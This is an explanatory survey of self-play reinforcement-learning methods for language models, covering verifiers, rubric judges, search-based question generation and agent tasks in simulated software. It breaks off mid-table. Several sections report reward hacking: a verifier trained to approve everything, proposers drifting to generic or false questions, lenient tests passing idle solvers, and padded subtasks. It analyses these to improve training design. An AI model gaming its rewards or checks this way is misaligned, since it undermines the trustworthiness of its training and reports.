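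Training rewards each of the verifier's judgements for agreeing with the majority of its own judgements, which can reinforce a majority that is wrong. In exploratory runs, Yang and colleagues found that a verifier trained on this reward alone eventually marked every response as correct. They now favour training cases in which the verifier's majority agrees with the word-for-word check. That check is too crude to do all the scoring, but it is good enough to guard against this failure on the cases it can decide.

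### What a one-point loss can show

The table shows how Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored when Yang and colleagues removed one part of SPELL at a time. The model averaged 38.2 before training. The "multi-document" column averages scores on three sets of questions that each require facts from several documents. Frames contains questions about Wikipedia articles, and LongBench-V2 is a multiple-choice test on long texts.

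| Version | Financial reports | Frames | Multi-document | LongBench-V2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 45.8 | 46.7 | 63.1 | 33.2 | 47.2 |
| No grounding filter | 47.0 | 46.4 | 60.1 | 31.3 | 46.2 |
| Verifier trained without the word-for-word check | 46.6 | 47.1 | 57.7 | 31.3 | 45.7 |
| No memory of earlier questions | 45.6 | 46.6 | 54.2 | 30.8 | 44.3 |
| No verifier | 39.4 | 46.6 | 60.4 | 29.4 | 44.0 |
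| Proposer left untrained | 45.5 | 43.8 | 50.9 | 30.3 | 42.6 |

(The memory shows the proposer its last three solvable questions about a group of documents and asks for something harder.)

Removing the filter lowers scores by 1.0 point on average. Each score averages eight answers to every test question, which reduces the randomness from sampling answers but doesn't measure how much two training runs of the same system would differ. Halving the number of attempts per question, which is unrelated to grounding, lowers scores by 0.8 points. So the filter probably helps a little, but a one-point difference is too small to be sure.

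The pattern across benchmarks is at least plausible. Few models can recall the figures in a company's accounts, so the filter would remove few of the financial questions, and the score on the financial benchmark rose without it. But noise could also produce this pattern.

Even if the one-point loss were firmly established, it wouldn't show that false questions had been getting in. The filter mainly removes questions that the solver can answer from memory, and these may be poor practice for reading long documents. Checking a sample of rejected and accepted questions by hand would be a better test.

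The experiment does show that SPELL depends less on this filter than the Python systems depend on theirs. When Pu and colleagues removed the execution filter, accuracy fell to almost zero, whereas SPELL without its grounding filter still finished 8 points above the starting model. The solver's access to the documents probably explains much of the difference, because it lets the solver fail a question whose gold answer has no basis in them.

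### POP: a rubric written from a passage

All of these questions still have a short gold answer. Huang, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *Bootstrapping Post-training Signals for Open-ended Tasks*, apply self-play to medical advice, creative writing and general instructions, where good answers can differ in almost every word. (This is a different Huang from the first author of R-Zero.) Their system, POP, uses one model for every step:

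1. The model reads a passage of up to 1,024 words, then writes a request and a reference response.
2. Without the passage, it writes 32 responses to the request.
3. With the passage, the reference response and about ten of the other responses in view, it writes a rubric of up to five criteria. Each criterion has a weight and, where possible, a gold label taken from the passage.
4. It grades each response on each criterion as 0, 1 or 2. At this stage it has the rubric but not the passage.

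If criterion $k$ has weight $w_k$ and the response gets a grade of $s_k$ on it, the overall score is

$$s = \frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k w_k}.$$

Suppose a medical rubric gives factual accuracy a weight of 3, practical advice 2 and clarity 1. A clear, practical response with the wrong facts gets $(0 + 4 + 2)/6 = 1.0$. One with the right facts, passable advice and good clarity gets $(6 + 2 + 2)/6 = 1.67$.

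POP then takes the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each request and discards the pair if their scores tie or their lengths differ by more than 100 words. It trains on the remaining pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred response more likely relative to the other. The published system does this in a single pass and doesn't train the proposer with a separate reward, so it isn't a continuing loop like R-Zero or SPICE.

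One published example uses a passage from a paper on bacterial enzymes that can break down a modified building block of RNA. The solver is asked which enzymes might do this in humans, "given the context of the paper", and how to test them. Working out how to test them is a good open-ended task that no exact-match checker could grade. But the solver doesn't have the paper, so it has little chance of naming the enzymes.

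The rubric's gold label for the first half is a list of four enzymes from four species of bacteria. It leaves out the *E. coli* enzyme even though, according to the passage, this RNA building block is that enzyme's main target. A solver that named the *E. coli* enzyme could therefore lose marks for an answer the passage supports. Taking the label from a document didn't prevent the mistake, because the model still had to choose which facts to include.

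The table gives scores before and after training for two versions of Qwen2.5-7B.

| Benchmark | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (500 questions) | 26.7 → 29.6 | 40.4 → 41.1 |
| Creative Writing V3 | 42.3 → 44.3 | 59.8 → 62.6 |
| IFEval | 31.8 → 36.7 | 70.3 → 72.3 |
| ArenaHard | 12.3 → 16.2 | 50.1 → 53.8 |

An AI model grades three of these benchmarks, so some of the gain could come from learning a style that AI graders score highly. IFEval is the exception because it uses mechanical tests, such as whether a response stays under a word limit. The IFEval gains are encouraging, but training the base model directly on the reference responses gave a slightly higher score, 37.5.

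### When the rubric loses the document

Huang and colleagues removed the passage from POP in two stages, using the base model on the medical task. When the model wrote its rubrics without the passage, the HealthBench score fell from 29.6 to about 29. This drop could easily be chance, since the standard error of the full system's score, from repeated evaluations, is 0.75. The score fell further when the model also wrote the requests without a passage. The researchers suggest that these requests were worse and less varied. Replacing the rubric with a single rating from 0 to 10, made with the passage in view, lowered the score only slightly.

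A more direct test estimated how often POP prefers the worse of two responses, which would train the model in the wrong direction. Huang and colleagues call this reward hacking. They had GPT-4o-mini, a stronger OpenAI model, write its own rubrics and grade the same responses. It agreed with POP's order for 85.1% of the pairs when the rubric came from the passage, and for 82.0% when it didn't. Ties in GPT-4o-mini's ranking count as agreement, so both figures are somewhat too high.

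The document therefore removed about a sixth of the apparent errors. Choosing only the highest- and lowest-scored responses probably reduced errors more. Across all the responses to a request, the rank correlation between POP's scores and the stronger model's was only 0.34 with the document and 0.33 without it.

The errors come from both the rubrics and the grading. GPT-4.1-mini found fault with about 15% of 453 criteria, most often because they were vague. About 3% contradicted the passage. The grading was also too lenient. Given the same rubrics, POP's model scored a response higher than GPT-4o-mini did 56% of the time and lower 23% of the time.

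Lenient grading alone does little harm here, because adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change their order. Replacing POP's rubrics and grades with the stronger model's didn't significantly improve the HealthBench result either. So faulty grading doesn't seem to have limited the gains on this small dataset.

All of this treats another model's opinion as the truth. Huang and colleagues therefore also used requests from HealthBench, for which medical experts had written the rubrics. POP ordered its pairs the same way as the experts' rubrics 79.1% of the time, although GPT-4o-mini still did the grading. POP had no passage to work from in this test, so the 79.1% does not measure the quality of its grounded rubrics.

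### SCOPE: a frozen judge

*SCOPE* (2026) uses rubrics in a continuing training loop, so it matters more that the judge is hard to fool. It trains a proposer and a solver, both of which can search for documents over several steps. The judge is a frozen copy of the base model. It uses the source document to write a rubric for each task, grades the solver's answers and decides which tasks are valid.

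The validity filter requires a task to refer to people, places or things that the solver can identify and look up, and to be relevant to the source document. The first requirement should reject a question about "a scale model" or "the paper", because the solver can't tell what to search for. SPICE relies on its prompt to prevent such questions.

Without these checks, the proposer drifted into writing generic tasks unrelated to the document, because they earned a high reward. The proposer is rewarded for tasks at the edge of the solver's ability. A vague request for advice on teamwork might reliably get middling grades whatever the solver writes, so it would appear suitably difficult without requiring any knowledge.

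Freezing the judge prevents the drift that SPELL's verifier suffered, since the judge can't learn to approve everything. But any weakness it starts with lasts throughout training, and the proposer and solver have many rounds in which to find it. The judge, which is the base model, also doesn't improve, so it may become unable to tell a good answer from a very good one as the solver gets better. The source document helps when the answers differ in their facts, but less when they differ in reasoning or style.

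### CasePlay: a rubric for the questions

*CasePlay* uses a rubric to grade questions rather than answers. Its tasks are multiple-choice questions about medical case reports, so it can score answers by simple matching, as SPICE does. The rubric covers each question's use of clues, depth of reasoning and wrong options. The solver's model acts as the judge. It is given the question, the gold answer and the proposer's reasoning but not the case report, so it can't check whether the report supports the gold answer.

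The proposer's training signal combines these three grades with R-Zero's difficulty reward. The system first standardises each part within a group of questions, then adds them up:

$$A = A_{\text{difficulty}} + 0.2\,(A_{\text{clues}} + A_{\text{reasoning}} + A_{\text{options}}).$$

With the small weight, 38% of questions were ones the solver got right sometimes but not always, compared with 27% when the rubric had little influence. With larger weights, the questions became more complex but less suited to the solver's level.

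The table gives averages over the seven medical and science benchmarks for Qwen3-8B-Base, with every method starting after the training on worked examples.

| Method | Average |
|---|---|
| Before self-play | 63.1 |
| SPICE | 63.7 |
| DARC | 65.0 |
| CasePlay | 66.2 |
| CasePlay without assigned topics | 64.9 |
| CasePlay without the rubric | 64.3 |
| CasePlay with an untrained proposer | 63.2 |

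The rubric adds 1.9 points and the assigned topics add 1.3. Without the rubric, CasePlay falls behind DARC, so steering the proposer through each report isn't enough. Leaving the proposer untrained removes almost the whole gain, whereas in AZR it lowered the score by only 1.4 points. This may be because a usable program is easier for a model to write than a hard medical question, so the model has more to learn about writing the questions.

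To check the judge, *CasePlay* compares the judge's grades with those of DeepSeek-V3.2, a much larger model. The correlation is 0.71 for the average grade, but only 0.63 for the quality of the options, which depends more on medical knowledge. The rubric grades rose during training, but this is weak evidence that the questions improved, because the proposer was rewarded for raising those grades. The benchmark scores are better evidence because they are based on correct answers set in advance by people who did not make the judge.

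### What a model's judgement costs

Rubrics make it possible to train on stories, treatment plans and advice, which an interpreter or an exact-match rule can't grade. How much the loss of a mechanical check matters depends on the kind of mistakes the judge makes. If POP's wrong pairs were random, they would act like randomly reversed scores, and reversing 15% of pairs would still leave the average training signal at 70% of its strength.

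But when a model grades its own responses, its mistakes are unlikely to be random. If it tends to mistake a confident tone for accuracy, for instance, it will make the same error on thousands of requests, and those errors will add up. The model has few opportunities to exploit such a preference in POP's single pass but many in a loop like SCOPE's, and a trained proposer can also learn to choose the subjects on which the judge gives high scores most readily.

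Grounding a rubric in a document helps most when it lets the grader compare a response with the source instead of relying on opinion. A grader with a gold label only has to decide whether a response contains certain facts, which is much easier than deciding whether a medical answer is good. In the sample of POP's medical rubrics, however, accuracy made up only 22% of the criteria, while relevance made up 25% and clarity 18%. A passage provides little basis for grading relevance or clarity, so those grades depend mostly on the model's own judgment.

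## Search Self-play: questions built with a search engine

SPICE gives its proposer one passage per question, so the question can draw only on that passage. With a search engine, a proposer can follow a fact from one document to another and write a question that depends on several. *Search Self-play* (Lu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) uses the same model as proposer and solver, and lets it search in both roles. The proposer is rewarded when the solver fails, so the system first checks that the proposer's own search results lead to the answer.

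### From an answer back to a question

The proposer starts with an answer, drawn from a list of 50,000, and the number of searches the question should require. It searches for facts connected to the answer and works backwards to a starting clue.

In one published example, the answer is Castle Drogo, a country house in Devon. The proposer found that Edwin Lutyens designed it and also created a garden at Hestercombe House with Gertrude Jekyll. Its question was which 20th-century castle in Devon was designed by the architect who created that garden with Jekyll. The solver, which is given only the question, searched for the architect, then for a castle in Devon by Lutyens, and answered correctly.

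Simple rules reject questions that are empty or very short, that contain the answer, or that the proposer wrote without searching. A model then tries to answer each remaining question from the documents the proposer retrieved, without searching. Lu and colleagues call this check RAG verification, after retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model answers from retrieved documents. If the model gives the original answer, the question is used in training, where the solver makes five attempts at it with up to ten searches each.

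Search Self-play rejects questions that a model cannot answer from the retrieved pages, so a made-up answer usually fails. If the proposer had named the wrong architect, the pages would not have led to Castle Drogo. SPELL's grounding filter instead rejects questions that the solver can answer without documents.

### Why the game needs a check

The proposer's reward is 1 minus the solver's pass rate. A question that the solver fails in all five attempts earns the maximum of 1, whether it is very hard or false. Without a check, the proposer could most easily maximize its reward by writing false questions. SPICE gives only 0.04 for a question that no attempt gets right, and AZR gives nothing, so their rewards discourage this tactic, whereas Search Self-play has to rely on the check.

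Lu and colleagues also considered rewarding the proposer for passing the check, but found that training on both goals at once was inefficient. They used the check as a filter instead and gave rejected questions a reward of 0. The share of questions that passed still rose during training, from almost none to about half.

When the proposer earned −0.1 instead of 0 for each rejected question, the share of valid questions fell towards zero. The solver's reward kept rising, but only because it was practising repeatedly on a small set of old questions. AZR gives invalid proposals −1 without this collapse. The update rule may explain the difference. AZR compares each reward with an average, so a proposal that beats the average becomes more likely even when most proposals fail. Search Self-play uses the proposer's raw reward, so when nearly every question fails, a penalty makes nearly everything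 the proposer writes less likely, and there are few successes to reinforce. Lu and colleagues saw the proposer's output become more random, which produced still more invalid questions.

### A question that beats the check

Lu and colleagues add unrelated documents to the check, taken at random from the proposer's other searches in the same batch. They explain why with a hypothetical case in which the proposer retrieves five biographies and asks, "Who is the earliest-born individual?" A model given those five documents can compare the birth dates and pass the check. The solver can't tell which five people the question is about, so searching freely won't help, and the proposer gets its full reward.

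The question will fail if an added document describes someone born earlier, because the model will name that person. If each added document has a one-in-four chance of describing such a person, the question passes 75% of the time with one added document, 32% with four and 13% with seven.

Adding random documents helps with questions whose answer depends on which other documents are present, but it does less about ambiguity. In one case, the proposer had the answer Otis Williams and wrote the question "Temptations singer". The Temptations have had many singers, but the retrieved documents mostly featured Williams. In one attempt, the solver answered David Ruffin, another Temptations singer, and the system marked it wrong. In another, it answered Williams and got the reward. A few random documents would rarely mention another member, so this question would usually still pass. Adding the results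 of a search for the question itself would probably be a harder test, because those results would include other members of the group.

### How much the check adds

Lu and colleagues tested the check on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The general questions come from three benchmarks and mostly need a single fact. The multi-hop questions come from four others and need facts from several documents. The first row shows averages of the untrained model's published scores.

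| Version | General | Multi-hop |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.2 | 36.5 |
| No check | 49.5 | 36.7 |
| Check, no unrelated documents | 58.5 | 38.2 |
| Check, one unrelated document | 58.5 | 36.9 |
| Check, four unrelated documents | 60.0 | 41.6 |
| Check, seven unrelated documents | 57.8 | 35.9 |

Without the check, self-play taught the model almost nothing, but the model kept its abilities, unlike in Pu and colleagues' Python runs, where removing the execution filter destroyed them. One likely reason is that when every attempt misses a false gold answer, the solver doesn't change, so the question only wastes a place in the batch.

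The nine-point gain on general questions is far too large to be noise. The best number of unrelated documents is less certain. Most benchmarks contribute 500 test questions, and one has only 125, so the multi-hop averages have a standard error of roughly 1.4 points. These averages also go down, up and down again as the number of documents increases. Seven documents may well be too many, since Lu and colleagues suggest that the extra text confuses the model doing the check, but it would take repeated runs to show that four is better than none.

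### Results, and training one role at a time

The table gives averages over all seven benchmarks. Search-R1 is a model that other researchers had already trained to search, using reinforcement learning on questions written by people.

| Starting model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 22.3 | 48.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 41.5 | 49.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.7 | 46.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 52.5 | 56.3 |
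| Search-R1-7B | 53.9 | 55.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 55.1 | 58.5 |

The base model made the most striking gain, 26.4 points, but finished slightly below the instruction-tuned version. Much of what it learned was probably how to follow instructions and use the search tool. After self-play, both 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models scored below Search-R1, a model of the same size and family trained on human questions. So human questions still worked better, although adding self-play to them raised the score by another 1.8 points.

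Training only one role on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave much smaller overall gains. The group averages below come from the published benchmark scores.

| Trained role | General | Multi-hop | All seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 48.2 | 36.5 | 41.5 |
| Solver | 53.3 | 37.4 | 44.2 |
| Proposer | 57.3 | 30.0 | 41.7 |
| Both | 60.0 | 41.6 | 49.5 |

With a fixed proposer, the solver soon answered about 90% of the questions correctly, and its scores on two held-out benchmarks rose and then fell. Training only the proposer helped a lot with general questions, presumably because building a question involves practice in searching. But it hurt performance on multi-hop questions, so the model still needs practice at answering questions.

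### What the system takes from outside

People supplied the answers used in training, although Lu and colleagues describe the training as needing no supervision. The 50,000 answers come from public training sets, including those of Natural Questions and HotpotQA, two of the seven test benchmarks. Training doesn't use the human-written questions that went with these answers, but the model still practises on the kinds of people, places and dates that come up in the benchmark questions. The mix of topics stayed balanced throughout training, partly because the answers were drawn at random from a fixed list.

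A larger model also helps by checking the questions. By default, this is Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, even when the model in training has 7 billion parameters. Lu and colleagues do not report how well a small model would check its own questions. The larger model may also know some answers from memory, so a question could pass even if the documents don't support its answer.

A language model also judges whether the solver's answer means the same thing as the gold answer. It can accept "Roger" when the gold answer is "Roger (alien)", a cartoon character, while exact matching would reject it. The judge's only inputs are the question and the two answers, so, like SPELL's verifier, it can't detect a wrong gold answer.

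The search engine covers a fixed copy of Wikipedia from 2018 and returns three passages per search. Because the copy is fixed, a page can't change between the proposer's search and the solver's, which makes the check repeatable. But it also limits the questions to what Wikipedia contained in 2018. The tests use the same copy, so the gains don't show how well the model would do on the live web. Searching also doesn't change the documents, whereas an agent working in real software has to deal with the effects of its own actions.

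### Dr. Zero: no list of answers

*Dr. Zero* (Yue, Upasani and colleagues, 2026) drops the list of answers. The proposer gets a document and a number of steps, or hops, from one to four. It picks something in the document, searches for a related fact, and continues from there until it reaches an answer. The proposer makes no searches for a one-hop question and three for a four-hop question. By default, the system requests one-, two-, three- and four-hop questions in the ratio 4:3:2:1.

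This gives the proposer more freedom, but no separate step tests whether the answer is right. The prompt demands support from the document or the search results at every hop, and the reward excludes questions that the solver always or never gets right. If $k$ of five attempts match the proposer's answer, the difficulty reward is

$$\frac{5-k}{4} \quad \text{for } 0<k<5, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

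Up to 0.5 more is available for correct formatting. Removing the reward at $k=0$ takes away the incentive to write questions that nobody can answer, but ambiguous questions still do well. For a true pass rate $p$, the expected difficulty reward is

$$\tfrac{5}{4}\left[(1-p)-(1-p)^5\right].$$

If a question has five equally likely answers and the proposer chose one of them, $p$ is 0.2 and the expected reward is 0.59. A sound question that the solver gets right half the time also earns 0.59. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that their safeguards reduce but do not eliminate wrong and ambiguous answers.

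Their published examples include some of these errors. Given a document about Steven Febey, an Australian footballer who played for Melbourne, the proposer decided to ask who else had played for the club in both the 1988 and 2000 grand finals. Its first search didn't answer this, so it chose Robert Harvey on the basis of "historical knowledge", searched for that name and declared the answer confirmed. Harvey spent his whole career at a different club, St Kilda. Another question asks which formula, "based on the carbon equivalent", predicts whether a spot weld will fail, and the gold answer is "The carbon equivalent formula". Search Self-play's check would probably have caught the first error, and its rule against questions that contain their answer is meant to prevent the second kind.

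Even so, the system works fairly well. The table compares it with Search-R1 and a version of R-Zero to which Yue and colleagues added search. The table uses the same seven benchmarks, with scores converted to percentages.

| Model | R-Zero with search | Search-R1 | Dr. Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 25.6 | 32.7 | 32.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | – | 38.4 | 37.2 |

These scores require an exact match with the reference answer, so they are not comparable with Lu and colleagues' scores, which come from a model's judgement. Dr. Zero and Search-R1 nearly tie overall at 3 billion parameters, but Dr. Zero averages higher on the three general benchmarks (46.7 against 40.8) and lower on the four multi-hop ones (22.0 against 26.6).

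Removing the starting document lowered the 3-billion-parameter model's average after one round from 30.4 to 24.5, the largest drop from any change that Yue and colleagues tried. They attribute the drop to less varied questions. Although a search engine can reach all of Wikipedia, a proposer that has to choose its own starting point seems to keep returning to similar topics. Search Self-play's list of answers probably keeps questions varied in the same way.

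The 7-billion-parameter model scored 36.6, 37.2 and 36.0 after its three rounds of training, and further rounds brought little or no improvement. Yue and colleagues attribute part of the larger model's instability to a problem with how the software encodes text across several searches.

Training without a list of answers seems to work in more than one model family. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *π-Play*, reran Dr. Zero on Qwen3-8B, and it averaged 39.3 against 34.7 for Search-R1. Their own system also uses the proposer's record of searches, but for teaching instead of checking. A copy of the model is shown how the proposer built the question and guides the solver word by word. On Qwen3-4B-Instruct, this raised the average from 37.9 to 39.6. Showing the copy only the final answer gave 37.7, so the solver evidently learns more when the guidance draws on the route to the answer. But if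 the proposer has followed a false trail, as with Harvey, the guidance will be wrong too.

### SearchMaster: questions that really need several searches

A proposer can visit several documents and still write a question that can be answered using just one of them. *SearchMaster* (Tan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) calls these pseudo multi-hop questions. Its proposer also starts from a document, but it must write down a chain of linked facts as it searches and base the question on the whole chain.

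Four filters then reject proposals that involved too little searching, lack a required part, fail a validity check, or ask something that a model can answer without searching. A frozen copy of the starting model applies the last two. Together, these two filters combine a test like SPELL's with a test of the evidence. The validity check is weaker than Search Self-play's in one respect, because approving a plausible mistake is easier than making the same mistake independently. The frozen model sees the proposed answer and judges whether the evidence supports it, whereas Search Self-play makes a model find the answer itself.

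Tan and colleagues also change how the system measures difficulty. A low pass rate may mean only that a question is obscure, even if one search settles it. They count the different search queries in each successful attempt and take the smallest count, $h_{\min}$. If some but not all of the eight attempts succeed, the proposer's reward is

$$0.2 + 0.8\min\left(\frac{h_{\min}}{10},\,1\right).$$

If three attempts succeed after 3, 9 and 12 searches, the reward is 0.44, because the shortest successful attempt took only three. "Temptations singer" would receive 0.28 if a single search produced a lucky match. The reward is less reliable when a question takes many searches because its clues are vague, since that question could get as much as one with a long but clear series of clues.

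The last change penalizes agents for opening too many documents per search. SearchMaster's agents choose which search results to open, and during training they opened more and more documents for each search. In the worst attempts, 56.3% of the extra openings were of documents they had already seen. The penalty starts above 1.5 openings per search and reaches its maximum of 0.5 at 2.5. It applies to both roles, but it doesn't test the questions themselves.

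Tan and colleagues measured question quality by having GLM-5, a much larger model, classify 10,000 questions from each of three versions of the proposer. GLM-5 counted a question as invalid if it gave away its answer or if the evidence didn't support the answer.

| Proposer | Needs several documents (%) | Only appears to (%) | Invalid (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, ordinary prompt | 24.2 | 47.1 | 28.7 |
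| Qwen3.5-9B, chain prompt | 45.6 | 38.6 | 15.8 |
| Trained SearchMaster, chain prompt | 78.6 | 15.0 | 6.4 |

With the ordinary prompt, fewer than a quarter of the proposer's questions met its instructions. This may help explain Dr. Zero's weaker multi-hop scores, although Dr. Zero uses a different prompt and nobody has classified its questions this way.

The better questions went with better searching. On BrowseComp-Plus, a set of 830 difficult research questions, the 9-billion-parameter model improved as follows:

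| Version | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Before training | 30.1 |
| Self-play with a pass-rate reward | 45.2 |
| With evidence chains | 53.3 |
| With the search-depth reward | 52.9 |
| With both | 57.7 |
| With both and the opening penalty | 60.2 |

As the solver improved, the easiest successful route to an answer settled at two or three searches under the pass-rate reward but stayed between eight and ten under the search-depth reward. All the self-play versions use the same filters, so the experiment doesn't show how much the validity check contributes.

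Across six benchmarks, the average score rose from 38.2 to 51.5 for this model and from 51.3 to 62.5 for one with 27 billion parameters. Training used only a fixed collection of about 15 million documents, but five of the six benchmarks use the live web, so these results are better evidence of general searching skill than tests on the training corpus would be. Training takes a lot of computation. Each starting document can lead to eight questions with eight attempts at each, and an attempt can involve up to 200 tool calls. The solver then trains on the attempts at only one of those questions.

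## Self-Challenging Agents, Explorer-Zero and Self-play SWE-RL: tasks set inside working software

Unlike a search, an action in working software can change what the agent is able to do next. For example, cancelling an order in a shop's database may make a later request impossible. Software with a state that the model acts on is called an environment.

Writing tasks for an environment from its documentation alone is hard. A proposer given only a list of the shop's tools might generate a task to return order #W000001 when no such order exists. It can avoid this by first looking up the customer and retrieving their orders. If it then carries out the return itself, it has shown that the task is possible.

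If the proposer writes the program that scores the solver's work, that program can be wrong in two ways. It may require something the request never mentioned, so that correct work fails, or it may check too little and accept wrong work. Running the program doesn't expose either mistake. In AZR, the Python interpreter computes the gold answer, but here it only reports whether the environment meets conditions that the proposer chose.

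### Code-as-Task: four parts that check one another

In *Self-Challenging Language Model Agents* (Zhou, Levine and colleagues, 2025), the proposer uses the tools for several steps, then writes a "Code-as-Task" item that has four parts instead of only a request and a test. The table uses an example from the proposer's prompt for Retail, a simulated online shop in which the agent talks to a customer and changes a database.

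| Part | In the example | What it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Exchange a steel water bottle for a glass one, using a certain credit card | Nothing by itself |
| Verification function | Looks up the order and compares the old item, the new item and the card with the expected ones | Wrong work by the solver, if the function is right |
| Example solution | The command that makes this exchange | Impossible requests, and tests that the intended solution fails |
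| Three failure cases | Near misses, such as the same command with the wrong new item | Tests that accept wrong work |

A checker resets the environment and runs the code. It keeps the item only if the example solution passes the verification function and every failure case fails it. Otherwise the proposer gets the error message and can revise the item.

The checks removed most of the items that Llama-3.1-8B proposed. Only 47.7% had a verification function that ran. Requiring the example solution to pass left 9.5%, and also requiring the failure cases to fail left 5.2%.

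To find out what the filters were removing, one of the researchers read 50 of the solver's attempts for each version of the method. When the proposer explored and wrote a test but no example solution, its tasks were only slightly better than requests written without exploring, and many were still impossible or ambiguous. For this small model, most of the improvement came from requiring the proposer to produce a working solution.

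But the example solution also led more attempts to score 1 without doing what the customer asked. Some tests were so lenient that they passed even if the solver did nothing, and removing tests that reject their own example solution leaves a larger share of these lenient ones. Suppose 5 of every 100 tests accept anything, and only a tenth of the other 95 accept their own example solution. The filter then keeps all 5 lenient tests and about 9.5 of the others, so the share of lenient tests rises from 5% to 34%.

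Failure cases expose tests that accept anything, because those tests accept the failure cases too. With the full set of filters, the researcher found no undeserved successes in 50 attempts, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. However, the failure cases cover only the mistakes that the proposer thought of. For example, a test that checks only one order will still pass a solver that also cancelled a different one.

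Many attempts still failed through no fault of the solver, mostly because the instruction left out necessary information. For example, one instruction was a request for help returning "one of my latest orders" that didn't specify which order. The example solution can't reveal this omission, because the proposer had already chosen an order when it wrote the solution. SPICE has the same problem when its proposer writes a question that can't be understood without the passage.

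These leftover errors probably do less harm than lenient tests would. In their main experiments, Zhou and colleagues train the solver only on attempts that score 1, so an impossible task wastes computation but adds no training examples. A lenient test would reward wrong actions, and the solver would then be trained on them.

### What the solver gained

The main experiment used 800 tasks and 12,000 attempts, all by Llama-3.1-8B, with a fixed proposer. The baseline is Proposer-Agent-Evaluator (PAE), an earlier method in which the model writes requests without exploring and then judges its own success. Scores are the percentage of benchmark tasks the model completed.

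| Environment | Before training | PAE | Self-Challenging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation | 20.3 | 27.6 | 31.8 |
| Web browsing | 16.2 | 14.0 | 44.9 |
| Retail | 8.9 | 9.8 | 13.0 |
| Airline | 2.5 | 0.0 | 4.2 |
| Average | 12.0 | 12.9 | 23.5 |

The average score nearly doubled, but more than half the gain came from web browsing. Scores in the two customer-service environments, where the requests are most complicated, rose by only a few points.

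In another experiment, a 70-billion-parameter model attempted the tasks, and the small model learned from all the larger model's attempts, whether or not they succeeded. PAE reached 30.1 and Self-Challenging 32.2. This kind of training does not use the test, so the much larger gap in the table probably comes more from reliable scoring than from better requests.

Filtering also made the small model's tasks less varied, as measured by the length of their example solutions, but the 70-billion-parameter model's tasks kept their variety. A small model is more likely to make a mistake in a long solution, so a filter that keeps only tasks with working code favours short ones.

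### Explorer-Zero: a saved state instead of a written test

*Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, 2026) checks the solver's work against a saved state of the environment instead of a written test. (This Liu is not the first author of SPICE.) The proposer explores, announces a task, carries it out and then writes the final request. The system saves the resulting state. The solver starts from the original state and succeeds if its changes match the saved ones.

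In one published example from AppWorld, a simulated set of phone and web apps, the proposer looked through a user's favourite songs and created a playlist of four of them. Its request gave the titles of the playlist and the four songs. A solver passes if it creates that playlist with those songs, whatever steps it takes.

The task is possible by construction, and the proposer doesn't write a test that could be wrong. But the request can still leave out something the solver needs. Without the playlist's title, for example, the solver could have matched the saved state only by luck. The validity filter rejects repeated subtasks and requires every app or object named in the request to appear in the proposer's actions, but it doesn't check that the request is complete. The share of proposals that passed the filter rose from about 45% to 80% during training.

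Matching a saved state also works less well when a request has many right answers. If the request were for "a playlist of four sad songs", thousands of playlists would be right, but only the proposer's four songs would pass. In the two text-based environments, ALFWorld (a household) and ScienceWorld (a science laboratory), the comparison ignores which of several identical objects the solver used, but this doesn't help when the right answers differ by taste.

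### Credit for part of a long task

Long tasks are a problem for GRPO because a group of attempts that all fail gives no training signal. If the solver has a 1% chance of success on each attempt, all 16 attempts in a group will fail 85% of the time. It would take 299 attempts per task to reduce that chance below 5%.

Explorer-Zero therefore lets the proposer mark subtasks as it works, and saves the state at each one. If the solver reaches $m$ of the $K$ saved subtask states, its reward is

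$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the final state matches} \\ m/K & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

with a reward of 0 for failure if there are no subtasks. Suppose a tenth of failed attempts complete one subtask and the rest complete none. The chance that 16 failed attempts all get the same reward is then $0.9^{16} + 0.1^{16}$, or about 19%, where it would otherwise be 100%. In training on AppWorld, the share of attempts with zero reward ended near 22% with subtasks and 39% without.

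The formula gives full reward for completing every subtask even if the task fails, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. In a published household task, the proposer takes a plate, cools it in the fridge and puts it back in the cabinet, with "cool a plate" as the only subtask. A solver that cools the plate but never puts it back has reached one subtask state out of one, so it gets 1, the same as for finishing. Scaling the partial reward to stay below 1 would avoid this.

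The proposer's reward has three parts. The difficulty part peaks at 1 when the solver completes the task half the time, as in R-Zero. The proposer also gets 0.3 for each subtask and 0.3 for each app it used (or each kind of action, in the text environments). These bonuses can outweigh difficulty. A task with three subtasks and two apps earns 1.5 even if the solver never completes it, while a task with one app and no subtasks earns at most 1.3. The proposer could exploit this by declaring pointless subtasks, and in the playlist example it did count logging in as one, against its instructions. But the researchers found that a larger share of steps fed into the final task with the subtask reward than without it, so padding doesn't seem to have become the norm.

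### How much acting first contributes

The table gives success rates on the benchmarks' own tasks. The first two columns are for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and the last is for a 30-billion-parameter one.

| Training | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1 | 7.0 | 25.2 |
| R-Zero, adapted | 24.3 | 24.8 | 47.3 |
| Self-Challenging | 66.4 | 35.7 | 51.9 |
| Explorer-Zero | 85.1 | 42.9 | 59.7 |
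| Human-written tasks | 95.7 | 49.6 | 62.7 |
| Explorer-Zero, then human-written tasks | 98.6 | 63.3 | 69.2 |

Explorer-Zero outperforms the other self-play methods in every comparison. On AppWorld, it comes within three points of training on human-written tasks. Its proposer learns during training, while Self-Challenging's is fixed, so the saved states may not explain the whole lead. The model in the last row also received more total training than the one in the row above.

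Four of the AppWorld runs come close to separating acting first from the saved state:

| How the proposer writes tasks | What counts as success | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|
| From the description of the environment | Most common final state among the solver's attempts | 29.5 |
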